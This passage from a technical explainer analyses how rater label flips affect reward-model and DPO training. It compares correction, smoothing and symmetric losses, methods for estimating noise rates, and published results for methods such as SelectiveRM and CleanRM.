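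Forward correction gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. Suppose the gap is −3, so the model gives the recorded winner only a 4.7 percent chance of being the better answer. With a flip rate of 25 percent, the label is much more likely to be wrong than right. Bayes' rule raises the 4.7 percent to only 13.0 percent, and the push on the gap is the difference, 0.083. The standard loss treats the label as certain, so it raises the 4.7 percent to 100 percent and the push is 0.953. As the gap becomes more negative, the push under forward correction shrinks toward zero.

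Forward correction protects the model from reversed labels but also slows its learning from its own mistakes. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair and the rater is right, the correction gives the rater's label less weight.

### Losses that need no flip rate

Both corrections require the developer to know the flip rate or guess it. Symmetric losses don't. A loss is symmetric if its values for the possible labels always add up to the same constant, C. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that random flips leave the optimum of such a loss unchanged. For two labels the proof takes one line. If a model's average loss on clean labels is R, its average loss on labels with flip rate η is

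(1 − η)R + η(C − R) = ηC + (1 − 2η)R

When η is below one half, this increases with R, so the same model minimizes both. The standard loss is not symmetric, because ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) varies with the gap, from 1.39 at a gap of 0 to 3.10 at a gap of 3.

For comparisons, a simple symmetric loss is σ(−Δ), the probability that the model gives to the recorded loser. It is symmetric because reversing the label turns it into σ(Δ), and the two add up to 1. It is half the mean absolute error, the symmetric loss that Ghosh and colleagues recommend for neural networks. The linear loss −Δ is also symmetric. According to *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), earlier work proved that it is the only convex loss with strong robustness to this kind of noise. Backward correction adds a multiple of this linear loss to the standard one, which is why the corrected loss has no lower bound.

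Symmetric losses discard information about how strong a preference is. If a share q of the labels favours A, the average of the symmetric loss σ(−Δ) is q − (2q − 1)σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward gap in A's favour. For any q above one half, this average keeps falling as the gap grows, so training favours an unlimited gap whether the majority is 51 percent or 99 percent. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved this for DPO and therefore kept a small share of the standard loss. They usually gave the symmetric part 14 times the weight of the standard part. With that weight, a pair whose labels favour A 70 percent of the time gets a predicted preference for A of about 95 percent.

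The guarantee is also weaker when the flip rate varies between pairs. Ghosh and colleagues show that a symmetric loss still finds the right model if every rate is below one half and some model can bring the clean loss to zero. If no model can reach zero, the chosen model's clean loss can be up to 1/(1 − 2η) times the best achievable, where η is the highest flip rate. A clean loss of zero is rarely possible on preference data because people disagree. Raters also reverse near ties almost half the time, so η can be close to one half. At a highest rate of 45 percent, the bound is ten times the best achievable loss.

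### The remedies compared

The table shows how strongly one label pushes the gap toward the recorded winner, which is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed. The flip rate and the smoothing strength are both 25 percent. A negative number means training narrows the gap.

| Loss | Δ = −3 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Smoothing | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Backward correction | 1.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
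| Forward correction (Unbiased Reward Model) | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Symmetric, σ(−Δ) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

When the reward gap is already wide in favour of the recorded winner, only smoothing narrows it. Backward correction keeps widening it at more than half its starting strength.

Under both corrections, the gradient from a label at −3 is about 2.65 times as large as the gradient from a label at 3, compared with 20 times under the standard loss. Because the corrections weight contradicting and confirming labels in the same proportion at every gap, they lead to the same best gap when a pair has enough labels. However, the size of their gradients differs along the way. Forward correction's gradient shrinks as the gap widens in either direction, so a few unlucky labels do less damage.

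In the earlier example of 100 clear pairs, ten of them with reversed labels, those ten supplied 92 percent of the summed gradient under the standard loss once the model was 99 percent confident. Either correction, set to a 10 percent flip rate, cuts that share to 48 percent. The symmetric loss cuts it to 10 percent, which matches the reversed pairs' share of the data.

The next table gives the best gap for a pair with unlimited labels, a quarter of them flipped.

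| True preference for A | Standard | Smoothing | Either correction | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.201 | 0.100 | 0.405 | Unlimited |
| 90% | 0.847 | 0.405 | 2.197 | Unlimited |
| 100% | 1.099 | 0.511 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The corrections reproduce the gaps that clean labels would give, including the unlimited gap on pairs where everyone agrees. Every loss in the table ranks A first, so the choice of loss would not affect best-of-n if each pair had unlimited labels and the network could fit every gap.

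None of these losses can detect a reversed label when the pair has only one label. If the only comparison of a good answer with a terrible one were reversed, and the network fitted that pair separately, all of them would train it to score the terrible answer higher. Smoothing at 25 percent would stop the reward gap at 1.099, so reinforcement learning with λ = 0.5 would multiply the odds of the terrible answer by 9. With the standard, corrected and symmetric losses, that multiplier has no limit.

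### Reward models trained with each loss

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods under conditions that suit correction. A small language model, GPT-2 Large, completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the gold reward model. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, flipped 40 percent of the labels at random, and trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons. After reinforcement learning, the average gold reward was 0.78 with the standard loss, 0.87 with smoothing, 0.94 with backward correction and 0.99 with clean labels. With DPO, backward correction reached 0.99, but smoothing scored 0.83, slightly worse than the standard loss at 0.88.

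Wang, Liu and colleagues used harder tasks and two base models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (1.7 billion). They flipped 0, 20 or 40 percent of the labels in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, and then trained reward models on the data. Each reward model picked the best of 20 answers, and GPT-5 compared that pick with the language model's default answer. Each cell shows the win rates, in percent, at 0, 20 and 40 percent added flips.

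| Base model and dataset | Standard | Smoothing | Backward correction | Unbiased Reward Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HH-RLHF | 80.0, 78.3, 69.7 | 80.7, 76.1, 70.1 | 79.9, 78.3, 72.4 | 81.4, 78.9, 72.6 |
| Llama, TL;DR | 79.4, 76.4, 69.1 | 80.8, 76.5, 69.9 | 77.3, 77.7, 68.6 | 82.8, 83.2, 77.5 |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | 63.4, 55.5, 43.9 | 64.2, 56.0, 46.2 | 65.7, 62.5, 52.1 | 67.6, 61.8, 58.2 |
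| Qwen, TL;DR | 81.3, 76.2, 63.3 | 80.4, 76.6, 66.4 | 76.8, 73.6, 64.7 | 81.5, 80.0, 71.6 |

The Unbiased Reward Model had the highest win rate in 11 of the 12 cases. Averaged over the four rows, its lead over the standard loss grew from 2.3 points with no added flips to 8.5 points with 40 percent flips. Smoothing's average win rate was within two points of the standard loss's at every flip rate. With Qwen, HH-RLHF and 40 percent flips, the answer the standard reward model picked from 20 lost to the default answer more often than it won.

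Because best-of-n ignores the size of the gaps, these gains must come from better rankings. The most likely reason is that forward correction gives less weight to labels that contradict what the model has already learned. Backward correction is designed to produce the same gaps but doesn't reduce the weight of those labels, and it did worse in most cases. The overall size of the gradient is an unlikely explanation. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tested a version that multiplies the loss by a constant to restore its peak slope, and this raised the average win rate by half a point with Llama and lowered it by half a point with Qwen.

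On UltraFeedback, with base models of 8 billion parameters and no added flips, the Unbiased Reward Model again did best. Its win rates were 72.5 percent with Llama and 64.6 percent with Qwen, against 68.9 and 54.3 percent for the standard loss. Smoothing lowered the win rate with both models. Backward correction scored five points below the standard loss with Llama but almost ten points above it with Qwen.

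Liang and colleagues compared DPO with its smoothed and backward-corrected versions on three datasets and two 7-billion-parameter models. In all six combinations, backward correction did worse than ordinary DPO with no added flips and better with 40 percent. The differences were often small, but the pattern fits the theory, because correction makes training noisier and so helps only when it removes enough bias. Adding the symmetric term produced the same pattern when they tested Mistral on UltraFeedback. It did 1.4 points worse than DPO without added flips, 1.4 points better with 20 percent and 3.7 points better with 40 percent. The 1.4-point loss is uncertain because they took the figure for DPO without added flips from a previously published model.

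Wang, Liu and colleagues did not see this crossover in their DPO tests, where backward correction beat ordinary DPO even on the original labels. Those labels may already have contained enough errors for correction to help. The error rate and the tuning both differ between datasets.

### Why smoothing can help with labels that are already noisy

Smoothing noisy labels looks like a mistake, because flips have already narrowed the reward gap and smoothing narrows it further. A 25 percent flip rate combined with 25 percent smoothing affects the loss as much as a 37.5 percent flip rate alone.

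In *Does Label Smoothing Mitigate Label Noise?* (2020), a study of image classification, Lukasik and colleagues found smoothing competitive with loss correction on noisy data, even though they acknowledged that it is equivalent to adding random label noise. They attributed this result to smoothing acting as a regularizer that shrinks the model's weights. The extra narrowing of the reward gap does not change which answer ranks first on a pair with plenty of labels, but it limits the gap that a network can build around a single label, right or wrong.

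If a network memorizes the ten reversed labels in the example of 100 clear pairs, 10 percent smoothing keeps the loss from falling further once the reward gaps on those ten pairs reach 2.197. The memorized labels then distort the scores of new answers less than they would without smoothing.

*To Smooth or Not?* (2021) reports that smoothing loses its advantage when noise is heavy, because the labels are already so mixed that more smoothing blurs the remaining signal. Under heavy noise, negative smoothing works better. It gives the recorded label a target above 1 and the others targets below 0, as backward correction does.

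The reward model results roughly agree with this. Averaged over the four rows of the win-rate table, smoothing beat backward correction by 1.6 points with no added flips, but lost to it by 1.7 points with 20 percent added flips and by 1.3 points with 40 percent. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Which pairs are smoothed may matter more than how strongly they are smoothed. Wang, Zheng and colleagues got their steadier reward models by smoothing only the tenth of HH-RLHF with the most suspect labels, which leaves the gaps on other pairs alone.

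### Why correction with the right flip rate can still overfit

Noise correction can fail even with the true transition matrix, though researchers have often blamed its disappointing results on poor estimates of that matrix. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (March 2026), Feng, Zhi and colleagues tested this explanation by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with noisy labels and giving forward correction the true matrix. Test accuracy peaked early, then fell until it was no better than without correction.

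The theorem about forward correction assumes unlimited data, where the network sees every input with its full distribution of labels. A real network sees one label per input and can fit each separately. The forward-corrected loss then keeps falling toward its minimum as the reward gap widens in favour of the recorded winner. If the label is reversed, the loss therefore favours an unlimited gap in the wrong direction, as the standard loss does. Feng and colleagues proved that, for random flips, a network that fits every label ends up with about the same accuracy with or without forward correction. Forward correction pushes the network less strongly to fit labels that contradict its predictions, which delays fitting the reversed labels but does not prevent it.

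Sampling error makes noise correction less accurate even before a network memorizes individual labels. Bae, Shin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning* that forward correction multiplies any error in the estimated label frequencies by the inverse of the transition matrix. For comparisons with flip rate η, the factor is 1/(1 − 2η). If the recorded share of labels favoring one response is off by 4 percentage points, the corrected share is off by 8 points at a flip rate of 25 percent and by 20 points at 40 percent.

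Symmetric losses have a similar weakness. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) notes that mean absolute error is hard to optimize and shows that networks trained with other robust losses can overfit noisy labels late in training. The guarantees for these losses also cover only the location of the optimum with unlimited data.

To limit memorization, *Label Noise* (2023), a paper on forward correction, proposes not letting the training loss fall below the lowest expected loss any model can achieve. That minimum is above zero because noisy labels are partly unpredictable. If raters would all agree but a quarter of the labels flip, it is 0.562. A network that memorizes every label can bring its training loss down to 0.288, so a training loss below 0.562 is a sign of memorization.

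Feng and colleagues instead limited what the network could learn by using an encoder pretrained without labels and by training on blended images, a technique called mixup. At 90 percent noise on CIFAR-10, forward correction alone reached 42.9 percent accuracy, compared with 42.7 percent for uncorrected training. Adding mixup and freezing the pretrained encoder raised accuracy to 82.5 percent. Mixup without correction or the encoder reached 52.2 percent, so most of the improvement probably came from limiting what the network could learn. Accuracy also rose steadily as they increased the number of labels per image from one to ten.

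Reward models trained for a single pass have less time to reach the bad end state. They also start from a pretrained language model, which may help as the pretrained encoder did. The problem returns with longer training. When Liang and colleagues trained Mistral on summaries with 20 percent of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 56.8 percent after one pass to 48.6 percent after three. Correction is unlikely to prevent such a decline if the network can fit each label separately.

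### Assuming too much noise

Wang, Liu and colleagues advise developers who don't know the flip rate to assume a high one. They prove that their loss still has the correct optimum as long as the true rate is no higher than the assumed rate, a property they call downward compatibility. If the rate varies between pairs, they recommend assuming a single rate at least as high as the highest true rate.

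The proof assumes that people unanimously prefer one answer in every pair. The right gap is then unlimited, so overcorrection cannot make it too wide. When people disagree, following the advice can make the gap too wide. In the birthday poem example, where 70 percent of people prefer one poem and raters make no mistakes, the right gap is 0.847. Assuming a flip rate of 25 percent raises the estimated share from 70 to 90 percent and the gap to 2.197. Assuming a rate of 40 percent makes the best gap unlimited for any pair where the recorded majority exceeds 60 percent. Reinforcement learning would then stop producing the second poem, whatever the KL penalty.

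Wang, Liu and colleagues also prove, with the same thresholds, that their loss still favours the majority's choice. That may be enough for best-of-n. But as the assumed rate approaches one half, their loss becomes a multiple of the symmetric loss σ(−Δ), which keeps no information about preference strength. Near ties have flip rates close to one half, so a developer who followed the advice for varying rates would end up with nearly the symmetric loss.

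A noise correction therefore depends on accurately separating raters' slips from real disagreement. It requires the rate of slips alone, and a developer who uses the overall rate of disagreement will treat minority preferences as mistakes.

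## Whether the noise rate can be estimated from preference data

A developer must know how common raters' slips are to correct for them, but a preference dataset records only which answers won. If 70 percent of a very large group of raters choose answer A over answer B, several flip rates fit that result equally well. The last column shows how much reinforcement learning with λ = 0.5 would multiply the odds of A over B.

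| Assumed flip rate | True preference for A | Reward gap | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.847 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 75% | 1.099 | 9 |
| 20% | 83% | 1.609 | 25 |
| 25% | 90% | 2.197 | 81 |
| 30% | 100% | Unlimited | Unlimited |

More labels for this pair would only confirm that 70 percent favor A. The flip rate of a single pair is what statisticians call unidentifiable, meaning that different rates predict exactly the same data. Still, if fewer than half of the labels flip, the rate can't exceed 30 percent, because at that rate every vote for B is already a mistake. To choose a row of the table, the developer needs extra information, and each kind depends on an assumption.

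### Clues in the comparisons themselves

In an anchor point, a pair where everyone would prefer the same answer, the other answer gets votes only through flips, so its share of the votes equals the flip rate. Developers can plant anchor points on purpose, such as by pairing a correct answer with gibberish. This assumes that raters err as often on the planted pairs as on the rest. If they reverse 3 percent of the planted pairs but 20 percent of comparisons between long technical answers, the estimate is far too low for the technical comparisons, where it matters most.

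Using the most lopsided pair in the dataset as an anchor point tends to overestimate the flip rate. Suppose the flip rate is 10 percent and the most lopsided true preference is 95 percent. The losing answer then gets 14 percent of the votes, so the developer estimates the flip rate at 14 percent. For another pair with a true preference of 80 percent, correcting with that estimate gives a reward gap of 1.609 instead of 1.386.

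The Bradley–Terry model gives a way to estimate the flip rate without anchor points. As described earlier, random flips stop reward gaps from adding up, and the flip rate can be worked out from the size of the mismatch. Suppose A beats B in 62.5 percent of records, B beats C in 62.5 percent and A beats C in 70 percent. Without flips, the first two figures imply that A should beat C 73.5 percent of the time. The three figures fit the model only at a flip rate of 25 percent, where the true preferences are 75, 75 and 90 percent. The mismatch is small, so each pair needs about 1,700 labels for the mismatch to equal two standard errors.

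This method assumes that true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but the preferences of a divided population may not. Suppose no rater makes mistakes, but a quarter of them hold preferences opposite to the rest and equally strong. A then beats B in 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5 percent, of records, and A beats C in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent. These are the same figures as before, so the developer would infer a flip rate of 25 percent and remove the minority's real preferences as if they were noise.

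### Clues from extra labels

When several people judge each pair, how often they agree is evidence of how often they err. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating error rates from this evidence. They assumed that every item has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each rater errs independently at a personal rate. The method starts from the majority votes and uses them to estimate each rater's error rate. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each true label, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

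In the simplest case, three raters are enough. If the first two raters err at rates e₁ and e₂, whatever the pair, then

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

With three raters, there are three such equations, one for each pair. If the pairs agree 74, 66 and 62 percent of the time and every rater beats chance, the raters' error rates are 10, 20 and 30 percent.

Assuming one true label is misleading when tastes differ. Suppose ten raters with an estimated error rate of 30 percent split seven to three over the two birthday poems. The odds that the first poem is the true winner are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the method gives it a probability of 97 percent and counts the three votes for the second poem as mistakes. With more raters split in the same proportion, the probability approaches 100 percent, even though 30 percent of people prefer the second poem.

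Asking each rater the same question twice helps reveal lasting differences in taste, but it can't separate slips from close calls. A rater who mildly prefers response A, and so chooses it 70 percent of the time, repeats a choice as often as one who is certain about A but slips 30 percent of the time. Raters may also remember their first answer.

A developer can also have experts relabel a small sample and compare the results with the original labels. If the true flip rate is 25 percent, the estimate from 100 trusted pairs has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. For the pair with a recorded share of 70 percent, underestimating the flip rate by that much lowers the gap from 2.197 to 1.67, and overestimating it by that much raises the gap to 4.11. With 1,000 trusted pairs, the range is 1.99 to 2.49.

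Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, set out two conditions for selecting the pairs in the trusted set. Selection must not depend on which answer people truly prefer, and every pair must have some chance of being selected. A trusted set of only easy pairs fails the second condition.

Qu and colleagues correct the data by weighting records that favor A differently from records that favor B. To turn a recorded share of 70 percent for A into a preference of 90 percent, the records for A need 3.86 times the weight of those for B. If 70 percent is the true preference, the weights should be equal. They prove that, with unlimited data, choosing the weights that minimize the loss on clean labels gives the right ratio.

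Clean labels are expensive, so the practical version of the method doesn't use them. It translates prompts into Chinese and back, and adjusts the weights so that the model's preferences change as little as possible when the prompt is reworded. The proof doesn't cover this substitute. A model that always favours the longer answer would do well by this measure, because rewording the prompt doesn't change the length of the answers.

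### One rate for unequal pairs

Most of these methods estimate one flip rate or one transition matrix for a whole dataset. Suppose raters reverse 5 percent of their choices on clear pairs and 35 percent on confusing ones, in a dataset with equal numbers of each. A developer who measures the average perfectly will correct every pair as if its flip rate were 20 percent. The table shows the result for two pairs with a true preference of 80 percent, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.386.

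| Pair | Recorded preference | Gap without correction | Gap corrected at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (5% flips) | 77% | 1.208 | 2.944 |
| Confusing (35% flips) | 59% | 0.364 | 0.619 |

Correcting with the average noise rate makes the gap on the clear pair more than twice as wide as it should be, and leaves the gap on the confusing pair less than half as wide as it should be. No correction would have been better for the clear pair. More labels would not help, because the average rate is already exact.

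Flip rates may also depend on which answer is truly preferred. For example, raters may often miss the merits of a short answer but seldom those of a long one. Each pair then has three unknowns, the two flip rates and the true preference, but only one recorded share from which to estimate them.

### What Cleanlab flags

Cleanlab is a widely used program that flags labels that look improbable given a trained model's predictions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* uses it to estimate noise rates for five datasets.

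| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

If the flags marked rater errors, the labels in SHP, which come from votes on Reddit comments, would be almost random. The error rate in HH-RLHF would be higher than even the 37 percent obtained by assuming that Anthropic's researchers were always right.

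The form of the data is a more likely explanation. HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons, while the labels in the other three datasets come from grades for single answers. The paper's reward models were trained on single answers, and its 321,600 HH-RLHF samples are nearly twice the number of comparisons in that dataset. So each answer was probably treated as one sample, labelled good if it won and bad if it lost. An excellent answer that lost to a slightly better one would then look mislabelled.

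A simple case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose raters never err, the two answers in a pair are independent draws, and a model judges quality perfectly but sees only one answer at a time. In a quarter of pairs, both answers are better than the median, so the loser looks mislabelled. In another quarter, both are worse, so the winner looks mislabelled. Since each pair has two labels, one label in four contradicts the model. If some prompts get much better answers than others, both answers in a pair usually fall on the same side of the median, and the share rises toward one half.

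The low figures don't prove that the labels are accurate either, since a model has to be fairly confident before it contradicts a label. Even with only 5 percent of labels flipped, the paper's best method explained just 38 percent of the variation in HelpSteer's labels, so the model may not have been confident enough to contradict the wrong ones.

Estimates also differ between models. Cleanlab flags 6 percent of UltraFeedback, but in *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), a separate reward model's rankings differed from the labels in 23 percent of the dataset's comparisons. Some of this difference may come from the second test using comparisons and Cleanlab using single answers. Neither count separates slips from close calls and unusual tastes.

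### Leaving inconsistent labels unmatched

The same Cleanlab estimates set the main control in SelectiveRM, the training method that *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* proposes. Optimal transport is the mathematics of finding the cheapest way to match one collection to another. SelectiveRM matches recorded labels to the reward model's predictions in five steps:

1. A frozen language model converts each answer and its prompt into a list of numbers that represents their meaning.
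2. The reward model predicts a score for every answer in the batch.
3. The algorithm sets a cost for matching any answer's label to any answer's prediction. The cost is the squared distance between the two answers' meanings plus the loss between the label and the prediction.
4. It finds the cheapest matching that covers a fixed share of the labels and leaves the rest unmatched.
5. Training lowers the loss on the matched labels only.

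The share of labels to match is one minus the estimated noise rate. If nine of ten nearly identical answers are labeled "good" and the tenth is not, the tenth label is hard to match, so matching 90 percent of the labels leaves it out.

SelectiveRM assumes that answers with similar meanings deserve similar scores, and that correct labels fit this pattern better than wrong ones. The paper acknowledges that systematic errors could cause the method to fail. A shared bias toward long answers is one such error. The paper also proves an upper bound on the loss against true labels, but only for the answers whose labels SelectiveRM keeps.

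The experiments treat HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as nearly clean, convert their grades to good or bad, and flip a share of the training labels. They leave out HH-RLHF and SHP, the two datasets that supposedly need the method most. Results are reported as R², the share of variation in the original test labels that the model explains. With 20 percent of labels flipped, SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A version that matched every label reached only 0.259 on HelpSteer, so leaving labels out helps with artificial flips.

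Llama 2 gained less from reinforcement learning than the earlier Qwen example might suggest, with its scores on three safety tests rising by 0.012, 0.036 and 0.013. Training lasted only 20 steps, partly to prevent overoptimization, so these results don't show whether the reward model would withstand heavy optimization.

### Two flip rates for every answer

CleanRM keeps all the labels and estimates how likely each one is to be wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, train a network to give every answer two rates, μ for recording a good answer as bad and ν for recording a bad answer as good. If r is 1 for a recorded "good" and 0 for a recorded "bad", the corrected label is

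(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

The network learns by comparing the corrected labels with a small clean set. For each batch, an algorithm finds the complete matching between the two with the smallest total difference in meaning and label, and training adjusts the noise rates to reduce that total. A second stage trains the reward model with backward correction, using each answer's own rates.

Pan and colleagues prove that the estimated rates approach the true ones, but the proof assumes away much of the difficulty. With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, the formula changes a recorded "good" to 1.29 and a recorded "bad" to −0.14. No valid choice of rates can raise a recorded "bad" above zero, so the formula can't correct a single wrong label. The proof replaces the single label with its average over cases that share the same true label, which a developer couldn't calculate without knowing the true labels. It also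 assumes that every answer has close neighbours that are truly good and others that are truly bad.

In their experiments, Pan and colleagues used 5 percent of the training data from the same three datasets as the clean set and corrupted the rest. The corruption rate varied from answer to answer, based on the predictions of a model trained on the original labels. The table gives R² on the original test labels. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always giving the average.

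| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, the best rival with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Replacing the individual noise rates with a single one removed more than half of CleanRM's improvement on every dataset except HelpSteer, where it removed a little under half. This is the best direct evidence that a single rate is not enough when noise varies. CleanRM's advantage over other methods depends partly on the measure, because several of them had a lower mean absolute error.

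The reward models also gave better results in reinforcement learning. For the language model Qwen3-8B, scores on the three safety tests rose from 0.665 to 0.794, from 0.287 to 0.515 and from 0.595 to 0.750. SelectiveRM reached 0.727, 0.432 and 0.661 on the same tests. Training again lasted 20 steps.

The study reports no comparison with a reward model trained on the clean labels alone. Those labels are 5 percent of the data, which is several thousand labels in a dataset such as PKU-SafeRLHF. Every method also started from an existing reward model, which may need few labels to adapt. The artificial noise was easier to estimate than human error because it followed a pattern produced by a similar network.

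SelectiveRM and CleanRM both learn from labels on single answers. Pan and colleagues point out that products collect such labels naturally, through clicks and likes, and leave the extension to pairs for future work.

### Estimating flips in comparisons

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a flip rate for each pair of answers from their length, their improbability under the language model, and the gap between their implied rewards. Its method, FA-DPO, uses these rates for forward correction. After a warm-up period, training alternates between updating the language model and updating the formula for the flip rate.

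Xu and colleagues prove that training finds the right preferences if the flip rates are correct, and that it finds the right flip rates if the predicted preferences are already correct. The data doesn't guarantee either starting point. For example, a true preference of 90 percent with 20 percent flips predicts the same records as a true preference of 10 percent with 80 percent flips. Which explanation the method chooses depends on the pattern the model learns first, during the warm-up.

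The tests of FA-DPO used a formula based on the same kinds of features to decide which labels to reverse, and every pair above a threshold was reversed. With 40 percent of UltraFeedback's labels reversed, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with FA-DPO ranked 70.8 percent of test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9 percent for ordinary DPO. Backward correction with a single rate scored 47.7 percent, worse than guessing. Real raters seldom get a recognizable group of pairs wrong every time, so FA-DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO is probably smaller in practice. When no labels were reversed, FA-DPO raised accuracy from ordinary DPO's 68.2 percent to 73.1 percent, but the win rate stayed at about 67 percent.

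FA-DPO also can't represent a preference for long answers. It uses only the size of the difference in length, so the flip rate is the same whichever answer is longer. In the earlier example, raters reversed 40 percent of their preferences for the shorter answer and 10 percent of those for the longer one, so a single rate can't describe both.

PLC-DPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, estimates during training whether each label is right, reversed or close to a tie. It compares the model's current reward gap (the recorded winner's reward minus the loser's) with the recent average. An unusually high gap counts as evidence that the label is right, an unusually low one as evidence that it is reversed, and one near the average as weak evidence for a tie. These estimates set the weights on the ordinary loss, the loss for the opposite label and a loss that shrinks the gap, respectively. Training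 begins with ordinary DPO and adds these corrections later.

Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and test, PLC-DPO won 60.5 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5 percent. A reward model judged most of these comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 200 answers instead, PLC-DPO won 56.8 percent and ROPO, the method with a mostly symmetric loss, won 56.5 percent.

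The weights only roughly separate reversed labels from the rest. After Cho and colleagues reversed 20 percent of the labels, the average weight for "reversed" was 0.47 on those labels and 0.20 on the others. Because there were four times as many of the others, they received about 62 percent of the total weight. Some of them may have been wrong from the start, but much of the correction was probably applied to correct labels.

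### When the minority is sincere

All these methods can mistake a lasting difference in taste for an error. One illustration in *CleanRM* compares an answer that offers practical help with one that offers empathy. Pan and colleagues call both appropriate, yet they treat practical help as the true preference and votes for empathy as noise.

In the birthday poem example, SelectiveRM can drop every minority vote, as cleaning by majority vote can. The reward gap then has no upper limit. If PLC-DPO reverses only half of the minority labels, the recorded majority share rises from 70 to 85 percent and the gap roughly doubles, from 0.847 to 1.735. CleanRM is safer if its clean labels come from a representative group and preserve that group's disagreements, because the corrected labels should then match the 70 percent share. If its clean labels are expert verdicts or majority votes, CleanRM also exaggerates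 the gap.

The main experiments can't show how serious the problem is, because researchers flip labels and then score each method on how well it recovers the original ones. A method gets no credit for preserving a minority view. Cho and colleagues ran one relevant check on MultiPref, where several people judged each pair. The average weight for "tie" was 0.081 when the raters were unanimous, 0.090 when they were divided and 0.100 when most of them chose a tie. The order is right, but the differences are tiny, and even on divided pairs over 90 percent of the weight still went to one answer being the winner.

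### The cost of a wrong estimate

Overestimating the flip rate is usually more dangerous than underestimating it. If the true rate for the pair in the first table is 25 percent, assuming 15 percent gives a gap of 1.299, which is too cautious but still better than no correction, while assuming 30 percent leaves the gap unlimited. A developer who is unsure of the rate should therefore assume a low one, contrary to the advice of Wang, Liu and colleagues to assume a high one.

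If the assumed flip rate is the same for every pair and below one half, an error in that rate changes the size of the gap on a well-sampled pair but not its direction. If each pair has its own rate, errors in those rates can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose raters make no mistakes, 80 percent of people prefer A to C, and 85 percent prefer D to C. If a method wrongly assigns a flip rate of 15 percent to the first pair and zero to the second, the corrected preference for A over C rises to 93 percent. The reward model then ranks A above D, and best-of-n picks the worse answer.
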